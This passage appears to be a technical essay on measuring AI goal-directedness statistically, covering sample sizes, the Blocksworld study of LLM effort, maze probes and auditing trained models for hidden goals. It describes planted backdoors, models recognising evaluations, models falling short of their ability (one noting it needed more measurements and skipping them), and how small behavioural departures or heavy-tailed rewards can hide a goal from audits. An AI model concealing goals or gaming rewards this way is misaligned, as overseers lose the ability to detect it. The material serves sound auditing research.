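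Testing many policies and keeping the best makes it harder to tell skill from luck. Suppose a breeder has 84,000 mice. All but one choose at random and find the cheese half the time, while the other finds it 80% of the time. After 50 runs each, about one of the random mice will have 40 or more successes, and the skilled mouse has a 0.58 probability of reaching 40. A mouse with such a record is therefore more likely to be lucky than skilled.

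The breeder can test whether the chosen mouse is skilled by running it 20 more times. The skilled mouse would succeed at least 14 times with 91% probability, and a coin-flipping mouse would do so with 6% probability. The breeder doesn't have to correct the new results for the size of the original search, because the mouse was chosen before the new runs.

Longer tests also make it less likely that a random policy will score well by luck. If M random policies are each tested on n runs, the best has an average s at which I(s) is roughly (log M) / n. Among 100,000 coin-flipping mice tested for 50 runs each, there is about a 70% chance that the best mouse succeeds in at least 40 runs, or 80%. With 500 runs each, the best mouse succeeds in only about 60% of them.

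New test runs sometimes need to include new situations. Imagine mice that, instead of flipping a coin on every run, each have a fixed, randomly chosen response to each of 50 different mazes. If we select a mouse that is right in 40 of them, it will be right in the same 40 every time, so repeating the test would make it look reliably skilled. In 50 new mazes, it would be right in only about 25. Whether the mouse counts as pursuing the cheese depends on which mazes the measurer cares about.

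### How many runs to plan for

Someone planning a test needs to know how many runs it takes to tell a goal-seeker from the baseline. The *Chernoff–Stein lemma* answers this for long records. Suppose the system's results have distribution q, the baseline's have distribution p, and the test must catch the system with some fixed probability below 1. The lowest false-alarm rate that any test can achieve then shrinks as exp(−n × KL(q, p)). For a false-alarm rate of α, this gives

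n ≈ log(1/α) / KL(q, p)

*The Okinawa Lectures on Entropy* (Landsman, 2026) presents these two roles of KL divergence together, as the rate at which the probability of unusual averages decays and as a quantity in hypothesis testing.

With a false-alarm rate of 1 in 1,000, the formula gives these figures for mice with different success rates:

| Chance of cheese per run | KL from uniform (nats) | Runs needed |
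|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.020 | 343 |
| 0.7 | 0.082 | 84 |
| 0.8 | 0.193 | 36 |
| 0.9 | 0.368 | 19 |
| 1 | 0.693 | 10 |

Weak goal-seekers are expensive to detect. Close to the baseline, halving a mouse's advantage roughly quadruples the number of runs.

The formula doesn't account for the chance of missing a real goal-seeker, so its figures are too optimistic for a short test. With 36 runs, the measurer must require at least 28 successes to keep false alarms below 1 in 1,000. The mouse that succeeds on 80% of runs passes that test only 72% of the time. With 56 runs and a threshold of 40 successes, it passes 96% of the time.

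A measurer can also watch one run at a time and stop when the evidence is strong enough. To do this safely, the measurer starts with a score of 1, multiplies it by 0.8/0.5 = 1.6 after every success and by 0.2/0.5 = 0.4 after every miss, and stops if it reaches 1,000. For a mouse that chooses by coin flip, the multiplier averages 1, so the chance of ever reaching 1,000 is at most 1 in 1,000, however long the test continues. A mouse that succeeds 80% of the time reaches 1,000 after 36 to 38 runs on average. Recalculating the tail probability after every run and stopping as soon as it falls below 1 in 1,000 would not give the same protection, because each new run is another chance to cross the threshold by luck.

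The number of runs also depends on what the test looks at. For the system that always gets the 3, a test based on total utility needs about 81 runs. A test for "always gets the 3" needs only 7, provided that the measurer thought of it before seeing the record. (Choosing among many such patterns afterward has a cost, as with searching for a goal.)

### Behavior that unfolds over many steps

So far we have treated each run as a separate choice. When one action affects the options for the next, something like the Gibbs conditioning principle still holds, and random behavior selected for success can even look planned.

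A walker in a corridor of three squares steps left or right with equal probability. The left square is a trap, and a step right from the right-hand square hits the wall and leaves the walker in place. About 1 in 34,000 walkers that start on the right-hand square avoid the trap for 50 steps. These survivors always went right from the middle square. Well before the end of the record, they stepped left from the right-hand square only 38% of the time, although both moves there are safe. A walker in the middle is one wrong step from the trap, so most of those that went there often were caught. The survivors therefore seem to keep away from danger, even though they all moved at random.

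Arriojas, Adamczyk and colleagues (2023), in *Entropy Regularized Reinforcement Learning Using Large Deviation Theory*, turn this resemblance into an exact correspondence. Entropy-regularized reinforcement learning looks for behavior that maximizes

expected total reward − (1/β) × KL(the system's behavior, the baseline's behavior)

where the divergence is between distributions over entire runs. The correspondence works as follows:

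1. Subtract a constant from the rewards so that the highest is zero.
2. Let a system follow the baseline, but remove it after each step with probability 1 − exp(β × reward). A step with the highest reward is always safe, and worse steps are more dangerous.
3. Keep only the systems that survive all N steps. The distribution of their runs is the one that maximizes the formula above.

For large N, the chance of surviving shrinks by a constant factor per step. This factor is the largest eigenvalue of a matrix built by multiplying each of the baseline's transition probabilities by the chance of surviving the step. The matching eigenvector gives every state and action a number u(s,a) that measures how good the prospects of survival are from there. The survivors' policy is then

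survivors' probability of a in s = baseline probability of a × u(s,a) / the same product summed over all actions

The corridor is a limiting case where the trap's reward is minus infinity, and its constant factor is 0.809. Each step without falling into the trap therefore adds −log 0.809 = 0.21 nats. The survivors' policy has the same divergence from coin-flipping per step.

Among other conditions, the mapping requires a long run, and the formulas describe the middle of the run better than its ends. On the last step, for example, the corridor's survivors have no later steps to survive, so on the right-hand square they step left half the time. In grid mazes, Arriojas and colleagues found that their results agreed with an exact calculation once runs were long enough, as they were at 290 steps.

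The system must also be able to get from any state-action pair to any other, without being locked into a fixed cycle. A task that ends at its goal violates this condition, so the agent is sent back to the start whenever it reaches the goal.

The main results of Arriojas and colleagues let the agent change the environment's dynamics as well as its policy. In a random environment, the surviving runs had favorable conditions as well as good moves, as in the earlier examples of luck without control. If the environment is deterministic, only the policy can change. The derivation for single choices then extends to long runs, and the tail-probability score for total reward tends to the same value per step as MEG. If the dynamics are random and the agent can't change them, the two measures can differ, and Arriojas and colleagues leave that case for later work.

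### Estimating chances too small to count

The obvious way to estimate a tail-probability score is to simulate the baseline many times and count how often it does at least as well as the system. Burenev and colleagues explain that the number of simulations needed grows exponentially with the length of the record. Estimating the coin-flipping mouse's chance of at least 40 successes in 50 runs to within about 10% would take about 8.4 million simulated records.

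*Importance sampling* avoids most of this work by simulating a process that succeeds often and correcting for the change. Here we simulate the 80% mouse. A record with k successes counts as zero if k is below 40, and otherwise counts as

0.5⁵⁰ / (0.8ᵏ × 0.2⁵⁰⁻ᵏ)

which is how much less likely the coin-flipping mouse is to produce it. At 40 successes this weight is 6.5 in 100,000, and each further success divides it by 4. The average over all the simulated records is an unbiased estimate of the chance we want. About 58% of the records now contribute to it, and some 350 are enough for the same accuracy.

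The best process to simulate is close to one that typically produces records like the lucky ones. For long sequences of actions, this is the survivors' policy, which requires the eigenvector u. Nobody can calculate u exactly in a large environment, but Arriojas and colleagues give an algorithm that learns approximations of both u and the eigenvalue from random exploration, without a model of the environment.

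Another method is to copy the survivors. In the corridor, we could start with 1,000 walkers and, after every step, replace each trapped walker with a copy of a randomly chosen survivor. We would then multiply the fractions that survived each step to estimate the chance of surviving all of them. Running this for 50 steps would take 50,000 simulated moves, whereas without copying, all 1,000 walkers would probably be trapped by then.

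Both methods can fail without warning when the baseline has several ways to succeed. If the simulated process almost never takes one of them, the estimate will usually be too low, which makes the measured system look more goal-directed than it is. Comparing the estimate with direct counting on shorter records would catch some of these errors.

### When more runs add less than expected

All of these sample sizes assume that the baseline's runs are independent. Burenev and colleagues show that when each result tends to repeat the previous one, long streaks become common, so the average varies more around its expected value. Suppose the cheese always stays on the same side and the baseline is a mouse that repeats its last move 90% of the time. The chance of at least 80% successes then shrinks at 0.022 nats per run instead of 0.193, and the Chernoff–Stein formula gives 311 runs instead of 36.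 If results tend to alternate, the average varies less than with independent runs, and the usual calculation gives more runs than needed.

A factor shared by all the runs can cause a bigger problem. In another of Burenev and colleagues' examples, a single coin flip adds either 1 or −1 to the average of the whole record. As the record grows, the average settles near one of two values, and neither becomes improbable.

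Suppose that one maze in 100 has a floor that slopes toward the cheese, so that even a mouse moving at random gets the cheese 80% of the time. If the experimenter uses one maze for every run, the chance that a random mouse succeeds in at least 80% of runs never falls below about 1 in 200. This caps the score at 5.3 nats, and adding runs cannot reduce the false-alarm rate to 1 in 1,000. Splitting a long test between two randomly chosen mazes can reduce it that far, because both mazes would slope in only 1 in 10,000 tests.

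The theorems also assume that the system's behavior stays the same. A record can't rule out that a mouse will stop seeking cheese tomorrow, and a change partway through the record can hide most of the evidence. Suppose a mouse moves at random for 50 runs and reaches the cheese in half of them, then works out where the cheese is and gets it in all of the next 50. Its overall success rate is 75%, which gives about 13.1 nats of evidence by Cramér's formula. The second half gives 34.7. If the measurer looked for the turning point after seeing the record and tried 100 possible positions, they have to subtract log 100 = 4.6 nats, which still leaves about 30.

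## Measuring a language model on a task it has been given

Two language models each have to build the tallest tower they can from two of three blocks. The blocks are 9.35, 7.91 and 6.39 cm high, but the models have to estimate these heights from noisy measurements. The possible towers are 17.26, 15.74 and 14.30 cm high, so picking two blocks at random gives 15.77 cm on average. Both models average 16.5 cm, which is 0.73 cm above random. The first is bad at judging heights and could average at most 16.6 cm. The second could build the best tower every time but doesn't take enough measurements.

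Distance from random is the same for both models, so it doesn't distinguish a lack of ability from a lack of effort. Everitt and colleagues therefore divide it by the distance the model could have reached:

goal-directedness = (actual − random) / (reachable − random)

"Actual" is the model's average return on the task, and "random" is the average return of the uniform policy. "Reachable" is the highest average return that any policy with the model's measured capabilities could get. The first model scores 0.73/0.83 = 0.88 and the second 0.73/1.49 = 0.49.

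Here the random policy only sets the score's zero point. The score doesn't depend on how rarely a random policy would do as well as the model, so it isn't in bits. For a model with fixed capabilities, the score is a constant times the model's expected utility above the baseline. MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel's six requirements lead to this form.

A score of 1 means that the model makes full use of its abilities, even if they are poor, and a score of 0 means that it does no better than random. Scores can also fall below 0 or above 1. Suppose the task is to split the same three blocks into two towers so that the lower one is as high as possible. The lower tower is 9.35, 7.91 or 6.39 cm high, depending on which block stands alone, and a random split averages 7.88 cm. A model that could find the best split but chooses the worst scores about −1. Suppose instead that a separate test indicated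 that a model can think of only two of the three splits, so that the average height it could reach would be 8.87 cm. If it always chose the best split, it would score about 1.5, and the test result must have been too low.

### The Blocksworld study

In March and April 2025, Everitt and colleagues tested eight models: Gemini 1.5 Flash, 1.5 Pro and 2.0 Flash, GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The models worked in Blocksworld, a text environment where they give one command at a time, such as measuring a block or stacking it on another. Blocks are between 5 and 10 cm high, and each measurement has a random error with a standard deviation of 10% of the height. The instructions state that measurements are noisy and can be repeated any number of times. Each model attempted each task 30 times with three, four and five blocks.

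| Task | What the model has to do | Abilities tested separately |
|---|---|---|
| Information Gathering | Build the tallest tower from two blocks of unknown height | Estimating a block's height |
| Cognitive Effort | Split blocks of known height into two towers, with the lower one as high as possible | Listing possible splits, evaluating them, choosing the best |
| Plan and Execute | Do the same and build the towers, with a 20% chance that an action is replaced by a random one and a 20% chance of a distracting Wikipedia excerpt | The same three, plus building towers to order |
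| Combined | Plan and Execute with blocks of unknown height | All five |

A simulation turns the separate abilities into a reachable return. For Information Gathering, it repeats these steps 10,000 times:

1. Take the block heights from one of the model's real runs.
2. Add an error to each height, drawn from the errors the model made when estimating a height was its only task.
3. Choose the two blocks with the highest estimates and record the true height of their tower.
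4. Record the height of a tower of two randomly chosen blocks.

The average from step 3 is "reachable", and the average from step 4 is "random". For the other tasks, the simulation also samples the number of splits the model listed and the mistakes it made in evaluating, choosing and building them.

To calculate one score by hand for the three blocks above, suppose a model takes nine measurements when it only has to estimate a height, but measures each block once when it has to build a tower.

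1. Random choice averages 15.767 cm.
2. Averaging nine measurements cuts the typical error to between 0.2 and 0.3 cm. The model would then find the two tallest blocks practically every time, so it could reach 17.260 cm.
3. With one measurement per block, it correctly leaves out the shortest block 92.9% of the time. It leaves out the middle one 6.7% of the time and the tallest 0.4%. Its towers average 17.147 cm.
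4. The score is (17.147 − 15.767) / (17.260 − 15.767) = 1.380/1.493 = 0.92.

This model skips eight of every nine measurements and still scores 0.92, so a model can score close to 1 despite a large drop in effort. If this model also took only one measurement in the separate test, its reachable average would fall to 17.147 cm and it would score exactly 1. Everitt and colleagues assume that small tasks require less goal-directedness than large ones, but a model that made less effort than it could on both would appear fully goal-directed.

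### What the models did

Most models fell short of 1 on some tasks, especially those that required measuring. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest. They appeared to fall slightly short on Information Gathering and the Combined task, but the difference was too small to be sure of. *GDM paper* (GDM is Google DeepMind), a forum discussion of the study, puts these two models above 95% and GPT-4 above 70%.

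The models consistently took fewer measurements during larger tasks. In one Combined run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each of five blocks once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and went ahead without them. In an Information Gathering run with four blocks, the same model measured the two tallest blocks four times each and built the best possible tower.

Goal-directedness scores often differed from task performance. No model did Plan and Execute perfectly, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash scored very high for goal-directedness on it because they built towers about as well as they did in the separate test. GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o scored lower because they were nearly perfect at building towers to specification but did no better than the other models on the whole task.

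Long conversations could also have hurt the models' performance. To check, Everitt and colleagues led the Gemini models through the subtasks one by one in a single conversation. The models generally did better than when they had to organize the work themselves, with Gemini 1.5 Flash a partial exception, so conversation length doesn't fully explain the shortfall.

Gemini 2.0 Flash built somewhat better towers when prompted to "really go for it" and worse ones when told that its answer didn't matter. The effect was clearest with five blocks. Even with encouragement, the model stayed far below what it could have achieved, which is surprising given its score above 95%. This mismatch may arise partly because the scale is insensitive to effort.

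In *Motivation in Large Language Models*, Nahum, Sklar and colleagues (2026) found a similar asymmetry in five models, the newest of which was Gemini 2.0 Flash. Prompts that called a task pointless or futile reliably reduced performance, answer length and effort, as rated by another language model. Prompts that offered rewards or threatened punishment had mixed effects. These results are weak evidence about how strongly a model pursues a fixed goal, because a model may treat "There is no point in trying hard" as an instruction and try less hard to comply with it.

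Everitt and colleagues found that the models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks. Two other tests, which measured how readily a model rebuilt a fallen tower and how many measurements it took before settling on a height, gave similar rankings, with exceptions among the Gemini models. Everitt and colleagues conclude that goal-directedness is partly a property of the model and not just of the task. The evidence is limited, because the study had only eight models and one environment, and some of the tasks share subtasks. The researchers would like to see hundreds of tasks in dozens of domains.

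### Newer models

Participants in the forum discussion thought the test was nearly saturated, which would make it hard to tell whether later models are more goal-directed than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Everitt and colleagues also tried reasoning models but left them out of the study because these models often made up the environment's replies.

*On the Fragility of Tasks under Composition* (Li, Brockmoeller and colleagues, October 2026) shows the same pattern on harder material. The researchers took questions that a model had answered correctly in three out of three attempts and put several of them in one prompt. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions, Claude Opus 5 lost about 7 percentage points when it got ten questions at once. If it gets nearly all of these questions right one at a time, its accuracy on ten at once is about 0.93. Guessing among four options gets a quarter right, so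 its score under Everitt and colleagues' formula is about (0.93 − 0.25) / (1 − 0.25) = 0.91.

The models reasoned less about each question when a prompt contained more of them, even though they had plenty of room left to reason. With k questions in a prompt, the amount of reasoning per question was roughly proportional to k^m, where m had a median of −0.54 across models and datasets. At that median, each question in a ten-question prompt gets about 29% of the reasoning it would get alone. This reduction did the most harm on questions that needed long reasoning and little harm on easy ones.

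Li and colleagues describe this as a failure to budget reasoning, whereas Everitt and colleagues would count it as a lack of goal-directedness. The formula can't be used to settle which description is right. Dividing effort among several tasks may itself be an ability, which testing each task separately would not measure. The models may also be pursuing a second goal. Everitt and colleagues point out that developers may have trained them to give short answers and finish promptly, which conflicts with taking many measurements.

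### Measuring from the optimal policy

Arghal and colleagues used optimal behavior as their baseline rather than random behavior. They had GPT-OSS-20B, an open model that OpenAI released in 2025, navigate mazes, and compared its behavior with the shortest route. The mazes were square grids with sides of 7, 9, 11, 13 or 15 squares. Obstacle density ranged from 0, an open room, to 1, a maze with no circular paths. They made ten grids for each of the 30 combinations of size and density, and the model attempted each grid ten times.

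The model chose an optimal move 97.3% of the time in the smallest grids and 78.7% in the largest. Its accuracy was 100% in open rooms and 66.6% in the densest mazes. Arghal and colleagues also report the *Jensen–Shannon divergence*, which is the average of two policies' KL divergences from their equal mixture. Unlike KL divergence, it stays finite when the model makes a wrong move. If only one move is optimal, a model that picks it 80% of the time has a Jensen–Shannon divergence of 0.11 bits from the optimal policy, and a model that picks among four moves at random has a divergence of 0.55 bits. GPT-OSS-20B's divergence rose with both grid size and density.

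They then changed the grids without making them harder, by reflecting, rotating or transposing them, or by swapping the start and the goal. None of these changes made a significant difference in 300 pairs of grids, so the model probably wasn't relying on habits such as favoring one direction.

Adding a key changed the model's behavior. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal in every run. Another grid had two equally short routes, one with a useless key on it. The model picked up that key in 67.3% of runs. It reached the goal in 71.4% of runs, compared with 75.5% in an identical grid without the key, although it made a slightly larger share of optimal moves with the key (76.0% against 74.3%).

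A comparison with the optimal policy can easily miss an attraction like this, because a move toward the key counts as fully correct when it lies on a shortest route. Comparing the model's behavior with its behavior in a grid without the key revealed the attraction.

Distance from random and distance from optimal can also increase together. In an open room, two of the four moves are usually optimal, so always choosing one of them differs from random movement by log₂(4/2) = 1 bit per move. At density 0.8, GPT-OSS-20B's accuracy was 84.4%. If only one move is usually optimal there and the errors are spread evenly over the other three, the model's behavior differs from random movement by 1.13 bits per move. The model was further from optimal play in the denser mazes, but its moves there were also less likely to occur by chance.

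Distance from random is therefore useful for judging whether success could be an accident. Distance from optimal shows how far the model fell short of the best possible result, but it requires knowing the optimal policy, which is rarely possible outside small problems. Neither measure separates effort from ability. In the tower example, both models are 0.76 cm short of the best tower. For the first model, 0.66 cm of the shortfall comes from lack of ability and 0.10 cm from lack of effort, while for the second all of it comes from lack of effort. Splitting the shortfall this way requires the reachable average, which Arghal and colleagues don't measure, because they examine the model's internals instead.

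### What the activations added

A model that is pursuing the goal may still make a wrong move because it represents the maze incorrectly. To recover that representation, Arghal and colleagues trained *probes*, small classifiers that predict the contents of each square from the model's activations. The probes were right for 69% to 75% of squares, depending on the size of the grid. On average, they placed the model and the goal less than two squares from their true positions, but they often missed walls.

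Arghal and colleagues then worked out the best moves on each decoded map and found that 57.9% of the moves that were wrong in the real maze were optimal on the decoded map. They conclude that inaccurate internal maps explain a substantial share of the failures, which would otherwise look like a lack of goal-directedness.

Some of this 57.9% could be due to chance, since a random move is right half the time when two of the four moves are optimal on a map. The figure is an average over grids, and it ranges from 88.4% at density 0.2 to 37.4% in the densest mazes, where fewer moves are optimal by chance. To know how much the maps explain, we would have to compare these figures with the rate for random wrong moves. The real maze also predicts the model's moves better than the decoded maps do (86.9% against 82.5%). Arghal and colleagues attribute this to requiring the probe to give a single position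 each for the model and the goal. Allowing several candidate positions improves the fit, but it also makes more moves count as optimal whatever the model does.

They also found traces of plans. Before the model reasoned about its next move, a probe correctly predicted all of its next five moves in 7.3% of cases, compared with 0.1% for guessing each move at random. But routes through a grid often continue in a straight line, so a rule that repeats one direction would be a fairer comparison. After the model reasoned, the probe predicted the next move better (66.5%, up from 41.5%) but long sequences worse.

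Being able to read information from activations doesn't show that the model uses it. Arghal and colleagues replaced activations with ones from a maze where the model or the goal was somewhere else. Replacing them in one layer never changed the chosen move in 456 attempts. Replacing them in all layers did, but that comes close to showing the model a different maze. The internal evidence so far makes it plausible that mistaken maps caused some errors, but doesn't establish it.

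### Can any of this be objective?

Rajcic and Søgaard argue that goal-directedness can't be measured objectively, either from behavior or from internals. Their main objection to behavioral measures is that goals have no natural level of detail. A mouse that runs to the cheese may want this piece or any piece, may want it now or later, or may only want to stop being hungry. Each added condition gives another goal that the same behavior might fit.

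The objection applies to the Blocksworld scores. Suppose the goal is to build a tall tower without wasting time, and each measurement counts the same as losing 0.02 cm of height. Among strategies that measure every block equally often, measuring each block twice is now best. The model that measures each block once scores 0.98 instead of 0.92, although its behavior is the same.

They don't think examining a system's internals settles the question either. Besides objecting to Xu and Rivera's classifier, they argue that a goal may depend partly on things outside the system. For example, a mouse can learn to find cheese while representing only something yellow. Arghal and colleagues' probes face the same difficulty. The text version of each maze marks the goal with the letter G, so a probe that finds the goal may have found only a representation of that letter.

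The best reply is that the difference between two goals matters only if they lead to different behavior in some situation, which an experimenter can then test. Arghal and colleagues did this by putting a key on one of two equal routes. "Reach the goal" and "reach the goal, preferably by way of a key" fit the same behavior in an ordinary maze, but they predict different choices in this one. Explicitly penalizing measurements would similarly help to separate wanting a tall tower from wanting a tall tower quickly. If no possible test separates two goals, choosing the wrong one won't lead to a wrong prediction.

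The score still depends on the goal and the reference policies that the experimenter chooses. But the models kept roughly the same order when Everitt and colleagues changed the task and replaced the formula with a count of measurements. This is some evidence that the scores reflect a lasting difference between the models rather than mainly the experimenter's choices.

The level-of-detail problem is also milder in these two studies than in Rajcic and Søgaard's examples, because the prompt states the goal. It is worse when the observer has to infer a goal the model wasn't given.

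Rajcic and Søgaard accept that the measures can be useful if researchers state their assumptions and apply them in suitable settings. They are more hopeful about realistic simulations with many agents, where researchers could watch for features such as persistence without first specifying a goal. But researchers would still have to decide what the agent is persisting at. A model that keeps measuring a block may be persistent or stuck in a loop, and Everitt and colleagues found that weaker models sometimes did get stuck.

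## Testing a trained model for a hidden goal

Suppose a company trains a language model to be a more polite shopping assistant, then worries that the training also gave it a preference for one of two brands. The obvious reference model is the same model before this training. The company could test for the preference like this:

1. List the candidate goals before looking at any replies, and decide how to score a reply for each. For the goal of selling the first brand, a reply scores 1 if it recommends that brand and 0 if it recommends the other.
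2. Collect prompts like the ones customers send, and have both models answer them.
3. Work out how often the reference model would score at least as high as the trained model by luck.
4. Correct for the number of goals on the list.
5. Repeat the comparison for other models that started from the same reference model and had harmless training.

Suppose the reference model recommends each brand half the time, and the trained model recommends the first brand in 1,100 of 2,000 replies. The chance that the reference model would recommend it at least that many times is about four in a million, which gives a tail-probability score of 12.4 nats. If the list has 1,000 goals, the company subtracts log 1,000 = 6.9 nats to correct for searching over many goals. The remaining 5.5 nats correspond to a chance of about 1 in 230.

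This calculation assumes that the company knows the reference model's rate exactly. If it estimated the rate from only 2,000 replies, that estimate could be off too, and the score drops to about 7.2 nats, which leaves only about 0.3 after subtracting 6.9. The company should therefore collect many more replies from the reference model than from the trained one, which is easy because it can reuse them in later tests.

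### Ordinary training also causes departures

The first four steps account for chance in sampling. They don't rule out that politeness training changed the recommendations by accident, for example because the polite reviews in the training data mentioned one brand more often. All training changes a model's behavior, so a difference from the reference model is weak evidence of a hidden goal.

Suppose harmless training shifts the first brand's share up or down with a standard deviation of four percentage points. About 11% of harmless models would then move at least five points toward that brand. Collecting more replies would give a more precise estimate of the five-point shift, but it wouldn't show whether a hidden goal caused it.

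The company needs more harmless models to compare with the suspect model. If the suspect model is also harmless, it has a 1 in 20 chance of shifting further toward the brand than all of 19 harmless models. Lowering that chance to 1 in 1,000 would take 999 harmless models, or an assumption about how their shifts vary.

Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, show how much such controls matter. They planted backdoors in copies of a small open model. A backdoor is a hidden behavior that appears only when a prompt contains a certain trigger. For each backdoor, they also trained a control on the same prompts, trigger included, but with normal answers. One of their methods compares a model's weights with the original's to find which words it has learned to respond to. For some backdoors, this method ranked the trigger first or second, but it ranked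 the trigger just as high in a control without a backdoor, so a high rank alone doesn't show that a model has one. As far as Petrowitsch and colleagues know, nobody had previously used such controls to evaluate methods that compare a model with its original.

Several statistical tests check only whether two models differ. *Model Equality Testing* (2024) compares samples of text to check whether an online service is running the model it is supposed to. In another test, which *DiFR* (2025) summarizes, an auditor ranks one reply from the service against about 100 from the reference model. If the models are the same, every rank is equally likely. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) needs only the first token of each reply. It compares the average log-probabilities that two services report, then shuffles the results between them to see how often chance produces as large a difference.

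These tests suit an auditor who suspects that someone has swapped the model, but a developer who has just trained a model already knows that it differs from the reference. The test in *An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (Richter, He and colleagues, 2024) is more useful here because it ignores changes within a set tolerance. It also checks the evidence as it comes in while controlling the false-alarm rate. In experiments on toxicity and translation quality, it detected changes with hundreds of prompts. Harmless models would be a sensible guide for setting the tolerance.

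### How many conversations a test needs

Small departures take far more than hundreds of prompts to detect. By the Chernoff–Stein lemma, detecting a departure of 0.001 nats per conversation at a false-alarm rate of 1 in 1,000 takes about ln(1,000)/0.001 ≈ 6,900 conversations.

Two models can behave very differently and still depart from the reference model by the same 0.001 nats. One might recommend the first brand 52.2% of the time instead of 50%. Another might do something in one conversation in 10,000 that the reference model does in one in a billion. With 6,900 conversations, a test would detect the brand preference about 73% of the time. The rare behavior has only a 50% chance of occurring at all in that many conversations, and raising that chance to 95% takes about 30,000.

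To have a 95% chance of seeing a behavior at least once, an auditor needs about 3/p samples, where p is the fraction of inputs that trigger it, because the natural log of 20 is about 3.0. If one input in a million triggers the behavior, the auditor needs about 3 million samples. A service that handles a billion prompts a day would trigger it about a thousand times daily.

Someone also has to notice the behavior when it occurs. Suppose an automatic checker catches every real case but wrongly flags one harmless conversation in 10,000. Among 3 million conversations, it would flag about 300 harmless ones and three real cases.

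An auditor who knows what kind of input matters can do much better, since a few prompts of that kind may be enough. The prompts should also resemble real use, because a model that can recognize evaluations may behave differently outside them, which makes its behavior in tests weaker evidence. OpenAI's November 2026 system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol: The System Card*, reports more signs of the model recognizing evaluations.

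### What a small departure can buy

A test that finds no departure above 0.001 nats doesn't show that the model is harmless. How much a small departure can raise a hidden goal's utility depends on how that utility varies under the reference model.

Suppose this utility follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Raising its average by s standard deviations then costs at least s²/2 nats per conversation, which is the rate function for a normal distribution. Turning this around, a budget of D nats raises the average by at most

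σ × √(2D)

With 0.001 nats, the hidden goal can gain at most 0.045 standard deviations per conversation. With 2 nats, it can gain 2.

If the utility has a heavy tail, there is no such limit. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding t shrinks more slowly than any exponential as t grows. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that for any heavy-tailed reference distribution, another distribution can have an arbitrarily high average and a KL divergence from the reference arbitrarily close to zero. The proof shifts a tiny amount of probability to outcomes with extremely high utility.

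For example, suppose the utility exceeds t with probability 1/t² for every t above 1, so that its average is 2. Outcomes above a million then have a probability of one in a trillion. Raising that probability to 1 in 100,000 raises the average from 2 to 22 but adds only 0.00015 nats of divergence from the baseline per conversation. Giving outcomes above a billion a probability of 1 in 100 million raises the average by the same amount with about a 700th of the divergence. An auditor would need about 300,000 conversations for a 95% chance of seeing at least one of these outcomes in the first case, and 300 million in the second.

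Kwa and colleagues studied how developers train language models. Developers often use a *reward model*, which scores replies roughly as people would, and penalize the trained model for its KL divergence from a reference model. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes this as the most popular penalty as of 2026. If the reward model's errors are heavy-tailed, a model can get enormous rewards with almost no KL divergence while being no more useful than the reference model. Kwa and colleagues call this "catastrophic Goodhart", after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good one when people target it. If the errors are light-tailed and independent of real usefulness, and usefulness has no upper limit, developers can make the model as useful as they like by weakening the penalty.

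They then looked for heavy tails in two open reward models, using 30,000 sequences of random tokens in one test and 16,000 texts written by a chat model in another. Most of the reward distributions looked approximately normal, though one was ambiguous. They also searched for token sequences with unusually high rewards. If a chat model produced the best of these sequences 1% of the time, it would depart from its usual behavior by 13.35 nats, but its average reward would rise by only about 0.02. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) also notes that common open reward models often look light-tailed on familiar prompts, so its experiments create heavy tails artificially.

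These findings are reassuring about reward models, but a hidden goal has its own utility function, and its tail may look quite different. A shopping assistant can probably do only a little harm in any one conversation. A model that writes security software might do almost none in most conversations and an enormous amount in a few. (Strictly speaking, replies of limited length can't produce a true heavy tail, because there are finitely many of them. A distribution that looks heavy-tailed up to very large values causes much the same problem.)

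### How much of the departure the intended reward explains

A developer who knows how far training moved a model can ask how much of that movement the intended reward explains. *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment* (Yang, Salamatian and colleagues, 2024) shows that, for a given KL budget, the distribution with the highest expected reward weights each reply's reference probability by exp(α × reward), where α depends on the budget. Lucky records follow the same kind of distribution under the Gibbs conditioning principle. Yang and colleagues also prove that if a model stays within the budget and its expected reward is within ε of the maximum, its KL divergence from the reward-maximizing distribution is at most α × ε.

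Suppose the reward is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and the budget is 2 nats. The largest possible gain is 2, and α is also 2. A model that gains 1.9 is at most 2 × 0.1 = 0.2 nats from the ideal distribution. This limits how much unexplained movement there can be, but 0.2 nats is 200 times the departure that took 6,900 conversations to detect. The bound also can't reveal a goal if pursuing it raises the reward. If the reward model gives higher scores to replies that mention the first brand, replies from the ideal distribution will mention it more often too.

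Picking the best of N replies from the reference model has a similar effect to this kind of training. When no two replies have the same reward, the distribution of the best of 19 is 2 nats from the reference distribution. If rewards are normally distributed, the average gain is 1.84 standard deviations, close to the maximum of 2 at that distance. Yang and colleagues prove that the two methods become equivalent for long replies, assuming that tokens are independent and each adds its own reward. *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (Balasundaram and Rameshwar, 2026) extends this result to text in which each token depends on a fixed number of earlier ones. It also extends the large-deviations result for average reward, as long as the reward is a sum over neighboring parts of the text.

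This removes the least realistic assumption, but the equivalence holds only per token. Balasundaram and Rameshwar show that the KL divergence between the two methods, divided by the length of the reply, goes to zero. The total divergence can still grow with length, so the theorem wouldn't rule out a hidden goal whose effect is a few nats per reply.

### Forecasting behavior that has not yet appeared

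If a behavior is too rare to show up in a test, an auditor may still be able to extrapolate from replies that come close to it. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, do this with each prompt's *elicitation probability*, the probability that a random reply to it shows the behavior. A prompt that produces the behavior once in 10,000 replies looks safe if the auditor reads only one reply, but it is riskier than a prompt that produces it once in a billion. Their method works like this:

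1. Estimate the elicitation probability p of each test prompt, either from many replies or by reading the model's probability for a particular reply.
2. Convert each p into a score, −log(−log p).
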